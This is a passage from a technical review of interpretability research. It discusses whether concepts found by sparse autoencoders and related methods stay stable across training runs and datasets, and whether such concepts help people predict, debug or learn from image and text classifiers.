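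2. Pair each concept from the first run with exactly one from the second, so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds these pairs efficiently.
3. Report the average similarity of the pairs, or the share of pairs above a threshold, which is usually 0.7.

The second step makes a difference when two concepts have the same nearest neighbour. Suppose each run returns two concepts, with these similarities:

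| | Run 2, concept A | Run 2, concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, concept 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Run 1, concept 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The best matches in the two rows, 0.95 and 0.90, are both with concept A, so they don't show that both concepts returned. One-to-one matching keeps 0.20 and 0.90, because their sum of 1.10 is higher than the 1.05 from the other possible pair, 0.95 and 0.10. Since 0.20 is a weak match, only one concept returned.

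The count is reasonable, but the pairing is a little odd because concept 1 is paired with the poor match even though it is the closest to A. Two vectors this close to A must also have a cosine of at least 0.72 with each other, so the first run may have split one concept in two. One-to-one matching is therefore better for scoring a whole set than for deciding which of two similar concepts returned. In practice, the choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching often matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two methods gave almost identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

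The average similarity and the share of concepts that returned can give different impressions of the same result. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the concepts returned exactly and the other half vanished, or that every concept has a match with a similarity of about 0.5. If a concept needs a similarity of at least 0.7 to count as returned, the share is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

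### Results for data samples and seeds

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of 1,000 images and matched the results. They tested three image classifiers and averaged over ten classes. Lower numbers mean more stable concepts:

| Network | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
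| MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

PCA is probably unstable because it ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. If the activations vary about equally along two directions, changing a few images can be enough to rotate both. Among these methods, the more stable a method is, the higher its reconstruction error, so a very stable method can still describe the activations poorly.

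Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are usually much less stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. In most SAEs, each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder vector, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

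By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. These figures are low but far above chance. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,000 random directions to a given latent would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they increased the number of latents or allowed more to be active at once, and more overlap when they trained for longer.

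Very small dictionaries can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with just 15 latents to sort the sentences that a language model writes while reasoning into broad types. They trained it with five seeds and compared every pair of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a match with a cosine above 0.7. This supports the stability of their own categories, but it doesn't help someone who needs a large dictionary to find specific concepts, because 15 latents can capture only the broadest differences between sentences.

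### Is there a right answer to find?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, dividing an activation space is like dividing a country into regions. Some divisions are more useful than others, but there is no reason to expect two people to choose the same one.

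In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) think this is too pessimistic. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. They argue that two such SAEs must find the same concepts, apart from order and scale, if both rebuild the activations perfectly, the data are varied enough, and no two combinations of active concepts produce the same activation.

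Real SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly, and the theorem requires highly varied data. For 16 concepts with three active at a time, it relies on a special set of 940,800 examples. Much less seems to be enough in practice. On a problem of this size, with 50,000 random examples, TopK SAEs found concepts with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. Standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, reached 0.63.

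On real activations from Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that matched latents from different TopK runs had an average similarity of about 0.80. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share of latents rather than an average similarity. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, took activations from a different part of the model, compared only decoder vectors, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. Their 0.80 therefore shows what careful tuning can achieve, not how stable a typical SAE is. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, puts the usual share of latents that return at under 50% and recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

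Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than standard ones, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Dead latents, which are never active, may explain part of the disagreement. A dead latent gets little or no training, so its vector is unlikely to match any in another run. An SAE with many dead latents will therefore look unstable even if its working latents return reliably.

### What the unstable latents look like

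Gerasimov and colleagues examined the latents that do not return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one run, they measured its reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 runs that contained a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's vector. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

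Most of the useful information was in the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing random groups of stable latents with removing random groups of unstable ones. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

Stable and unstable latents also differed in meaning. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings (fragments of words) in 38.9% of cases for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32.0% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from a description alone whether a latent was stable, with 88% accuracy.

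More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues think that many of these latents are different ways of describing the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run returns the concept vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another returns

(⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔).

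No vector in the second set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the first, so all three concepts would count as lost at a threshold of 0.7. Yet if scores can be negative, as in PCA, either set can rebuild every activation exactly. SAE scores can't be negative, which rules out some alternative sets of vectors but not necessarily all of them.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea by finding the main directions among the unstable latents of one run and measuring how well they accounted for the unstable latents of another. These directions did almost as well as the second run's own. However, the unstable latents were spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a lot, so the agreement is less surprising than it seems.

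An experiment with artificial data shows more clearly that crowding concepts into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable. Of 100 true concepts in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

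### Do matched latents do the same thing?

Two latents with nearly identical decoder vectors can still be active on different inputs. If one is active on patches of sky and the other on patches of water, they aren't the same concept in any useful sense. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares the effects of removing each latent.

Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five SAEs with different seeds in each setting. For a latent and its match in another SAE, let δ be the change in the model's output after ablating the first and δ′ the change after ablating the second. The error is

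ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match with an effect in the right direction but only half the right size would just pass, because (1 − ½)² = 0.25.

In the table, a close match is a pair whose encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7:

| Setting | All matches that passed | Close matches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
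| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the test doesn't accept latents at random. But in the first setting, about two in five of the matches that most studies would have counted as successes had clearly different effects. The low overall shares may be partly due to the small training set of 4,000 images, and other SAEs could do better.

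Much of the difference is already visible at the layer where the latents act. If c is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between the latents' scores across the images, and r the ratio of their overall strengths, the error at that layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

With equal strengths and c = 0.95, the layer error is 0.20 if ρ is 0.95 but 0.86 if ρ is 0.6. Predicting a pass when this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. The layer error also takes little compute, so it would be a good addition to the usual cosine threshold.

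Li's results also cast some doubt on the idea that unstable latents are just different descriptions of a shared subspace. If they were, a suitable mixture of latents from the second SAE should replace a latent from the first. Li fitted such mixtures using all of the second SAE's latents. Each setting had hundreds or thousands of pairs that weren't close matches, but at most 11 of the mixtures for those pairs passed. The vectors may well span the same space, but the latents are apparently active on different inputs, which a fixed mixture can't correct. The studies used different types of model and SAE, so this doesn't refute the subspace explanation for GPT-2.

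### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tried to make concepts more stable by restricting where their vectors can point. An ordinary SAE lets them point anywhere, while an archetypal SAE requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. Averaging over millions of activations would be impractical, so the method first uses k-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each vector move a small distance away from these averages.

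For DINOv2, the average similarity between matched concepts from different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.542 for a TopK SAE. The archetypal SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well, explaining 89.3% of their variance compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE. NMF variants were equally stable but explained only 55% to 67% of the variance.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the archetypal runs were stable because of their starting point. They all began with the same cluster centres as their concept vectors, while the TopK runs began with different random vectors. The archetypal runs therefore agreed perfectly before any training, and the final comparison mainly showed that they hadn't drifted far apart. The paper distinguishes stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where they start apart and converge, and only stabilisation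 is evidence that the data determine the concepts.

They tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting vectors. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched concepts from two runs, so lower numbers mean more agreement:

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, same start as archetypal | 0.068 | 0.112 |

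The ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one once it had the same advantage. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, both types started from random vectors, and after 50 million tokens the distance between runs had fallen to about 0.17 for TopK but only to 0.35 for the archetypal SAE. The archetypal restriction seems to have slowed convergence.

Brzozowski and Chung also object to how cosine similarity was used. If all activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, vectors near them have a high cosine similarity whatever they represent. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The cluster centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine with one another of 0.298 before this correction and about zero after it. The archetypal paper describes a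 correction of this kind, but Brzozowski and Chung couldn't find it in the published code.

The argument about the starting point is convincing, and it holds for any measure of similarity. But the experiments cover only one class of images (rabbits), one layer of one language model, and one group of settings. They also don't challenge the method's other results. For example, Fel and colleagues made collages from known objects and checked whether single concepts could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 82% for TopK.

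A simpler approach is to penalise large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents still working after training, the share that returned with other seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

But the penalty left about 90% of the latents inactive. At the sparsest setting, around 1,700 of 16,384 remained active, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn much the same concepts, though they didn't test this.

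They also report that steering with a latent succeeded 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, they excluded latents without a valid description, which were 115 of the 300 sampled with the penalty and none of those sampled without it. If the excluded latents are counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

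Another possible cause is the encoder, which has to estimate all the scores in a single step. Choi and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that searches for the best scores for each input separately. Compared with the average of six existing SAE types, this made the concept vectors 17.6% and the scores 35.9% more consistent across seeds. The advantage over the best of the six would be smaller.

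Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This seems a sensible way to use several runs, but it requires training them all first.

### Changing the dataset

Changing only the seed can't show how much an explanation depends on the choice of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a classifier that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They kept the classifier and the explanation methods the same and changed only the probe dataset, the labelled images used to produce the explanation, comparing ADE20k with Pascal. The concepts came from people's labels rather than from a discovery method.

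The explanations changed considerably with the dataset. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names individual neurons gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons tested, including one labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Some of these changes were probably unavoidable, because the datasets have different labels and an explanation can use only the labels it is given. But the concept vectors also changed, even for concepts labelled in both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each dataset for 32 such concepts. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although both were good at detecting the concept in their own dataset. The researchers suspect that differences in content are responsible. For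 instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, so a "dog" vector may also pick up whatever tends to surround dogs in the dataset it was trained on.

They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. This is good advice for discovered concepts too, although the experiment doesn't measure how much those would change with a different dataset. Discovery methods may be even more sensitive to the dataset, since it determines both which concepts they find and the direction of each one.

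### Stable but meaningless, unstable but real

Stability is some evidence that a method finds the right concepts. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, the SAEs that agreed most across seeds also came closest to the true concepts, with a correlation of 0.90 for concept vectors and 0.99 for scores. But each data point was a whole method in one setting, so the result supports preferring stable methods but doesn't prove that any given stable concept is real.

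Stability can also reveal a problem that automated interpretability scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The latents could still get high interpretability scores, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, but very few were stable.

A stable concept can still be irrelevant to the output, as the fence is in the toy wolf classifier, even though a good method would find it every time. A stable concept can also be a mixture of several things. An SAE's sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two, so every run may merge things that always appear together.

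Real concepts can be unstable because they are rare. Song and colleagues found that the average similarity between matched latents was 0.964 for the most frequently active ones but 0.514 for the rarest. Some of the latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest available match in the other run was active on single characters inside longer words.

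An SAE with too many latents can be unstable even if it finds the true concepts. Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 latents on data with 80 true concepts. The latent that best matched each concept had an average similarity of 0.95 to it, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. They attribute this to several latents competing to represent the same concept. These averages exaggerate the gap between recovery and stability because the first covers only the 80 best matches, while the second includes all 160 latents.

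Failing to find a concept in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it, especially if the concept is rare. An unstable latent can still be useful if ablating it has the expected effect. But researchers who base a finding on such a latent should publish the trained SAE, because others may not get the same latent by training their own.

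## Do discovered concepts help people predict a model's decisions?

A concept set can be coherent, complete and stable and still not help people understand the model. Researchers test whether it helps by using forward prediction, the task from the CRAFT experiments in which people study explanations and then guess the model's output for new inputs. A guess is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For the toy classifier that outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow, the correct guess for a husky in the snow is "wolf".

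### The prediction test

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a forward-prediction test for heatmaps, which colour the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The test also works for concepts. They define

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations,

where accuracy is the share of guesses that match the model's output. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means that people did worse with them.

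Each participant completes three sessions. In each session, they study five images with the model's predictions and, in most conditions, an explanation of each prediction. They then guess the model's output for seven new images. The five studied images stay available so that participants don't have to rely on memory. The new images come without explanations, because an explanation could give away the answer. For example, if the heatmap were red for every image the model labeled "wolf" and blue for every "husky", participants could guess perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

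Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 online workers and analysed the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks. Each person took part in only one condition, which left about 30 people per condition in each of three scenarios:

- Husky or wolf: the classifier had learned from biased photographs to rely on the background, such as snow or grass.
- Leaves: the classifier separates two plant families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf, so participants have to work out which finer details it uses.
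- Kit fox or red fox: a standard ResNet50 often confuses these animals, and participants have to understand its mistakes.

One group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking regions and did not depend on the model. This controlled for the possibility that people pay more attention when they have something extra to look at.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Fel and colleagues used the same test for CRAFT and ACE. People who had studied CRAFT's explanations guessed the model's decisions on huskies and wolves correctly 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the time in the three sessions, averaging 94.5%. People without explanations averaged 61.6%, so the utility is 94.5/61.6 = 1.53.

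The table gives the average accuracy for each scenario, with the utility in brackets:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1) | 75.2% (1) | 59.9% (1) |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Best of six real heatmaps | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
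| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

The full version of CRAFT also maps where each concept appears in an image. Fel and colleagues tested a version without these maps because ACE doesn't have them, and that version still beat ACE in all three scenarios.

The husky result is strong evidence that discovered concepts can help people, because participants were right nine times in ten after studying only five images. The result for leaves is harder to interpret, partly because utility is a ratio. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible utility is 1.62 for huskies and 1.33 for leaves. CRAFT achieved 86% of the possible improvement on huskies and 44% on leaves. Its lead over the best heatmap on leaves is about one percentage point, which could easily be chance if CRAFT's groups of participants were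 about as large as those in the original study.

On foxes, people did worse with concepts than without. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points with CRAFT and 12.9 with ACE, so Fel and colleagues understate the result when they say that no method exceeded the baseline. With 30 people making 21 guesses each, the difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, and probably more because guesses by the same person aren't independent. The drop with ACE is therefore hard to attribute to chance, while the drop with CRAFT is less certain. The comparison itself is also somewhat uncertain, because the figures for people without explanations come from the earlier heatmap study, which may have recruited somewhat different people.

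Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People without explanations had apparently learned a little from the images, and people who also saw concepts had learned almost nothing.

### Why might concepts fail on foxes?

Colin and colleagues had already found that heatmaps didn't help with the foxes. They suspected this was because heatmaps show which parts of an image matter to the model's decision, but not which features of those parts matter. For example, a heatmap can show that the ears matter, but not whether the model responds to their shape or their width. To test this, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a measure that approximates human judgments of similarity. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions were very alike for every method.

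But concepts are supposed to show what the model sees. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents CRAFT as an answer to this weakness of heatmaps, yet on foxes CRAFT scored lower than all six heatmap methods. Either the examples of each concept didn't convey the difference that mattered, or something else went wrong. Crops of kit fox ears and red fox ears may look the same to most people. An intruder test could check this by placing a crop of one species' ears among crops of the other's. If people can't find the intruder, the examples don't make the difference between the species clear enough.

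Fel also considers that the problem may be the model, because it doesn't reason as people do. He trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to classify images, and reports that they adopted more human-like strategies and became more accurate. One could repeat the fox test with such a network. If concepts helped people predict its decisions, but not those of an ordinary network that made about as many mistakes, that would support this explanation.

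Another possibility is that the fox mistakes have no common cause. The husky classifier follows roughly one rule, which explains both its mistakes and its correct answers. The fox classifier might make one mistake because of lighting and another because of the animal's pose, and nobody could learn many rules like these from 15 images in a few minutes. Participants' accuracy with CRAFT on foxes fell over the three sessions, from 56.5% to 50.6% and then 49.4%, so a few more images aren't enough. A better test would use many more study images, or a set of mistakes known to share a cause.

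The concepts may also have been inaccurate or too complicated. For heatmaps, Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness, measured by a deletion test, didn't predict utility. They also estimated each heatmap's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file, and the fox heatmaps weren't unusually complex. Both results are about heatmaps, so they don't show whether the concepts had these problems. One would have to check whether a surrogate built from the fox concepts reproduces the network's mistakes, because if it doesn't, participants could hardly be expected to predict those mistakes.

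Finally, the concepts may have helped people recognise the species rather than learn what the model does. The model was wrong on half of the images, so someone who always named the right species would score 50%, close to what people scored with concepts. Researchers could test this by counting how often people's guesses matched the true species.

### Knowing the answer without knowing the model

People can often predict a good classifier just by doing its job themselves. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right on a share a of the inputs, and someone who knows nothing about it identifies the true class with probability h, whether or not the classifier is right. Their guesses match the classifier's output with probability

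ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

If a is 0.9 and h is 0.95, people's predictions match the model's decisions 86% of the time. That score looks like understanding, and even a perfect explanation would then have a utility of at most 1.16. If a is 0.5, the formula gives 50% for any h.

This is why Colin and colleagues balanced the images in the husky and fox scenarios so that the model was wrong on half of them. They didn't do this for the leaf scenario because they expected few participants to know any botany. With balanced images, people see far more mistakes than they would in normal use, so the utility score doesn't measure how well they would predict the model on a typical set of photographs.

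*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested how much people rely on what they already believe. Participants read a passage and a question, then marked the answer they expected a language model to give. One model answered questions fairly well. The researchers had trained the other to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared.

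Without explanations, participants matched the silly model's answer only 16% of the time but gave the true answer 48% of the time, although they saw the model's real answer after every question. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model helped a lot. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the words, plain gradients and integrated gradients:

| Explanation | Matched the good model | Matched the silly model |
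|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Integrated gradients ranked first for the good model and second for the silly one. Comparing methods only on a model that behaves as people expect can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method for understanding a model that doesn't. The explanations in this experiment were highlighted words, but the same problem applies to concepts.

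González and colleagues argue against hiding explanations during the test, because people can't learn a model's behaviour from so few examples and so fall back on their beliefs, and because the test no longer resembles the training. They kept the highlights visible but limited them to the highest-scoring words, so that the answer wouldn't be too obvious. This is a fair test of whether people can use an explanation they are given. However, the highlighted words may still include the answer, so the results are weaker evidence that people learned a rule they could apply on their own. Hiding the explanation makes the test harder but gives better support for a claim that people understand the model.

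### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied forward prediction, with 125 online workers and a scene classifier. Participants saw an image and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. The concepts were again labelled ones, such as "bed" and "sofa". Each concept had a positive or negative weight for each of four classes, and the program added up the weights of the marked concepts as participants worked. The prediction was the class with the highest total. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

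| Explanation | Accuracy | Present concepts that people noticed | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | 60.0% | – | 11.6 seconds |

With four classes, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The advantage of concepts over example images is at most 4.8 percentage points. Accuracy varied so much between people (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points) that a difference this size could easily be chance. There was also no group without an explanation, so we can't calculate utility as Colin and colleagues define it.

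Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the correct concept labels would have led to the model's prediction, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. More than a third of people's predictions were wrong because they had marked the concepts differently from the labels. Some mistakes matter more than others. In the toy classifier, for example, overlooking the snow changes the answer but overlooking the ears doesn't. The extra concepts in longer lists probably had small weights, which may be why accuracy hardly changed as the lists grew, even though people missed more concepts.

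When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones were correct more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This is sensible advice, but 32 isn't a sharp cutoff for how many concepts people can handle. People already missed more than a quarter of the concepts when given only eight, and the prediction task didn't include lists longer than 32.

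Longer lists of discovered concepts will presumably also take people more time to use and lead to more oversights. The exact percentages probably won't carry over, because a discovered concept usually comes as a set of examples without a name. People have to work out what the examples have in common before they can look for it in a new image, which should be harder than looking for a named object such as a sofa. On the other hand, a discovery method can choose concepts that matter to the model and that a labelled set may not contain. One could repeat the experiment with discovered concepts by treating a concept as present when its score exceeds a threshold.

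### Predicting text classifiers

Sun and colleagues tested whether concepts help people predict the outputs of text classifiers, including their own ECO-Concept, which had come first in their intruder test. The classifiers labeled 20 beer reviews as positive or not and sorted 20 news articles into four topics. The 24 participants first classified the texts themselves, then saw one method's explanations and guessed the classifier's output.

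| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

ECO-Concept has a utility of 1.22 on both datasets, but its test was too different from CRAFT's to compare this with CRAFT's 1.15 on leaves. ECO-Concept's participants could see the explanation while they guessed, and it showed how much each concept contributed to each class. ECO-Concept adds up such contributions to make its predictions, so participants could often read the answer off the explanation. The results show that the explanations are legible, but not that people learned to predict the classifier without them.

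Everyone did the round without explanations first, so part of the improvement could come from practice or from a second look at the same texts. Colin and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for using this order, and put different people in each condition to avoid this problem.

People can also predict many of a classifier's decisions by using prior knowledge to label the texts correctly. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every method's accuracy was between 80% and 90%, so anyone who gave the correct labels would match the classifier at least 80% of the time. Texts that the classifier got wrong more often would have been a harder test of whether people understood it.

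The ranking is uncertain too. Each result with explanations seems to be based on 60 guesses, so ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel would be one guess on beer reviews and two on news. The methods also don't all explain the same classifier, since ECO-Concept and ProtoTEx each have their own.

Sun and colleagues say their explanations increase people's trust in the predictions. For news, average confidence rose slightly, from 4.44 to 4.55. For beer reviews, it fell from 4.52 to 4.45, although people's guesses became much more accurate.

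### Language models in place of people

Testing one method in one scenario cost Colin and colleagues about $50, so thousands of comparisons would be expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave the task to language models. A prompt describes the classification task and lists the important concepts for each class, usually with the five words that activate each concept most strongly. It may also include example texts with the classifier's answers. The language model then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without explanations of those texts. With GPT-4o-mini as the predictor, running 24,560 experimental settings cost about $7 in total.

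Accuracy depends heavily on the dataset and the classifier, so Poché and colleagues compared methods only within the same setting and ranked them by how many of the other methods they usually beat. NMF came first, and sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. PCA and singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences were, so a high-ranked method may have won only by small margins.

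Poché and colleagues repeated a smaller set of experiments with two Gemini models, and the three language models produced nearly the same ranking, with NMF first each time. PCA now ranked above giving no explanation, so the lower rankings seem to depend on the choice of datasets and classifiers.

Language models' prior knowledge affected the results. When the prompt used the real class names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no significant difference. GPT-4o-mini seems to have classified the texts itself without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped once Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

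This fix creates a new difficulty, because if the concepts for Class_0 include words like "hospital" and "operation", the language model can infer that Class_0 means surgeons and go back to classifying the texts itself. The explanation then helps by revealing what the label means, without showing how this classifier differs from any other good one. In the experiments with real names, where the labels' meanings are already given, the explanations didn't measurably help. A more convincing test would use a set of texts, half of which the classifier gets wrong, as Colin and colleagues did with images. Poché and colleagues themselves say that the language models don't understand the classifier they have to predict, and suspect that this is because of how the concepts are presented.

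The main doubt is whether people would rank the methods the same way. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated with people's, but acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" for their own ranking. Agreement between three language models doesn't show that people would agree too, since the models could share habits that people lack. A language model can also read a 2,000-token prompt without getting tired or bored, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants overlooked more concepts as the list grew. A method that produces long, detailed explanations could therefore do well with language models and badly with people.

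Researchers could check the automated test by giving people and language models the same explanations and test texts, then comparing how they rank the methods. Until someone does this for concepts, the automated test is best used to choose a few methods, out of many, to test on people.

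## Do discovered concepts help people find biases, work better or learn?

Being able to predict a model's output isn't always useful in itself. Researchers have also tested explanations on three practical tasks, each with its own measure of success:

- Finding biases: people correctly identify which features of the input the model relies on, including ones it shouldn't use.
- Working with a model: a person who sees the model's suggestions makes more correct decisions with explanations than without them.
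- Learning from a model: people get better at the task itself, on new problems and without the model's help.

### Abstract animals with known biases

Nobody knows exactly which features a classifier of real photographs uses, so it is hard to tell whether someone has found its biases. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduced an image generator that avoids this problem. It draws two kinds of abstract animal, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and "Stretchy" has that pair moved outwards. Researchers control every other attribute, so they can link any of them to the class.

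Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used the generator to test discovered concepts. They made some leg positions equally likely for both animals, so that other clues could improve the classifier's predictions. In those ambiguous cases, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. When the legs made the class clear, Stretchies also tended to have round blocks and Peekies cubic ones, but block shape gave no extra information in the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

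To find out what the trained classifier used, they changed one attribute at a time. Changing the background or the posture sometimes reversed the classifier's answer but didn't move the logit in a consistent direction. A straight-line fit explained 93% of the variance in the logit's changes for leg position, 75% for colour, 31% for shape, and less than 1% for background and posture. The correct answer was therefore that only leg position, colour and shape were relevant.

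Each participant saw 50 images in one of three formats:

- The plain display sorted images into five columns by the classifier's score, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
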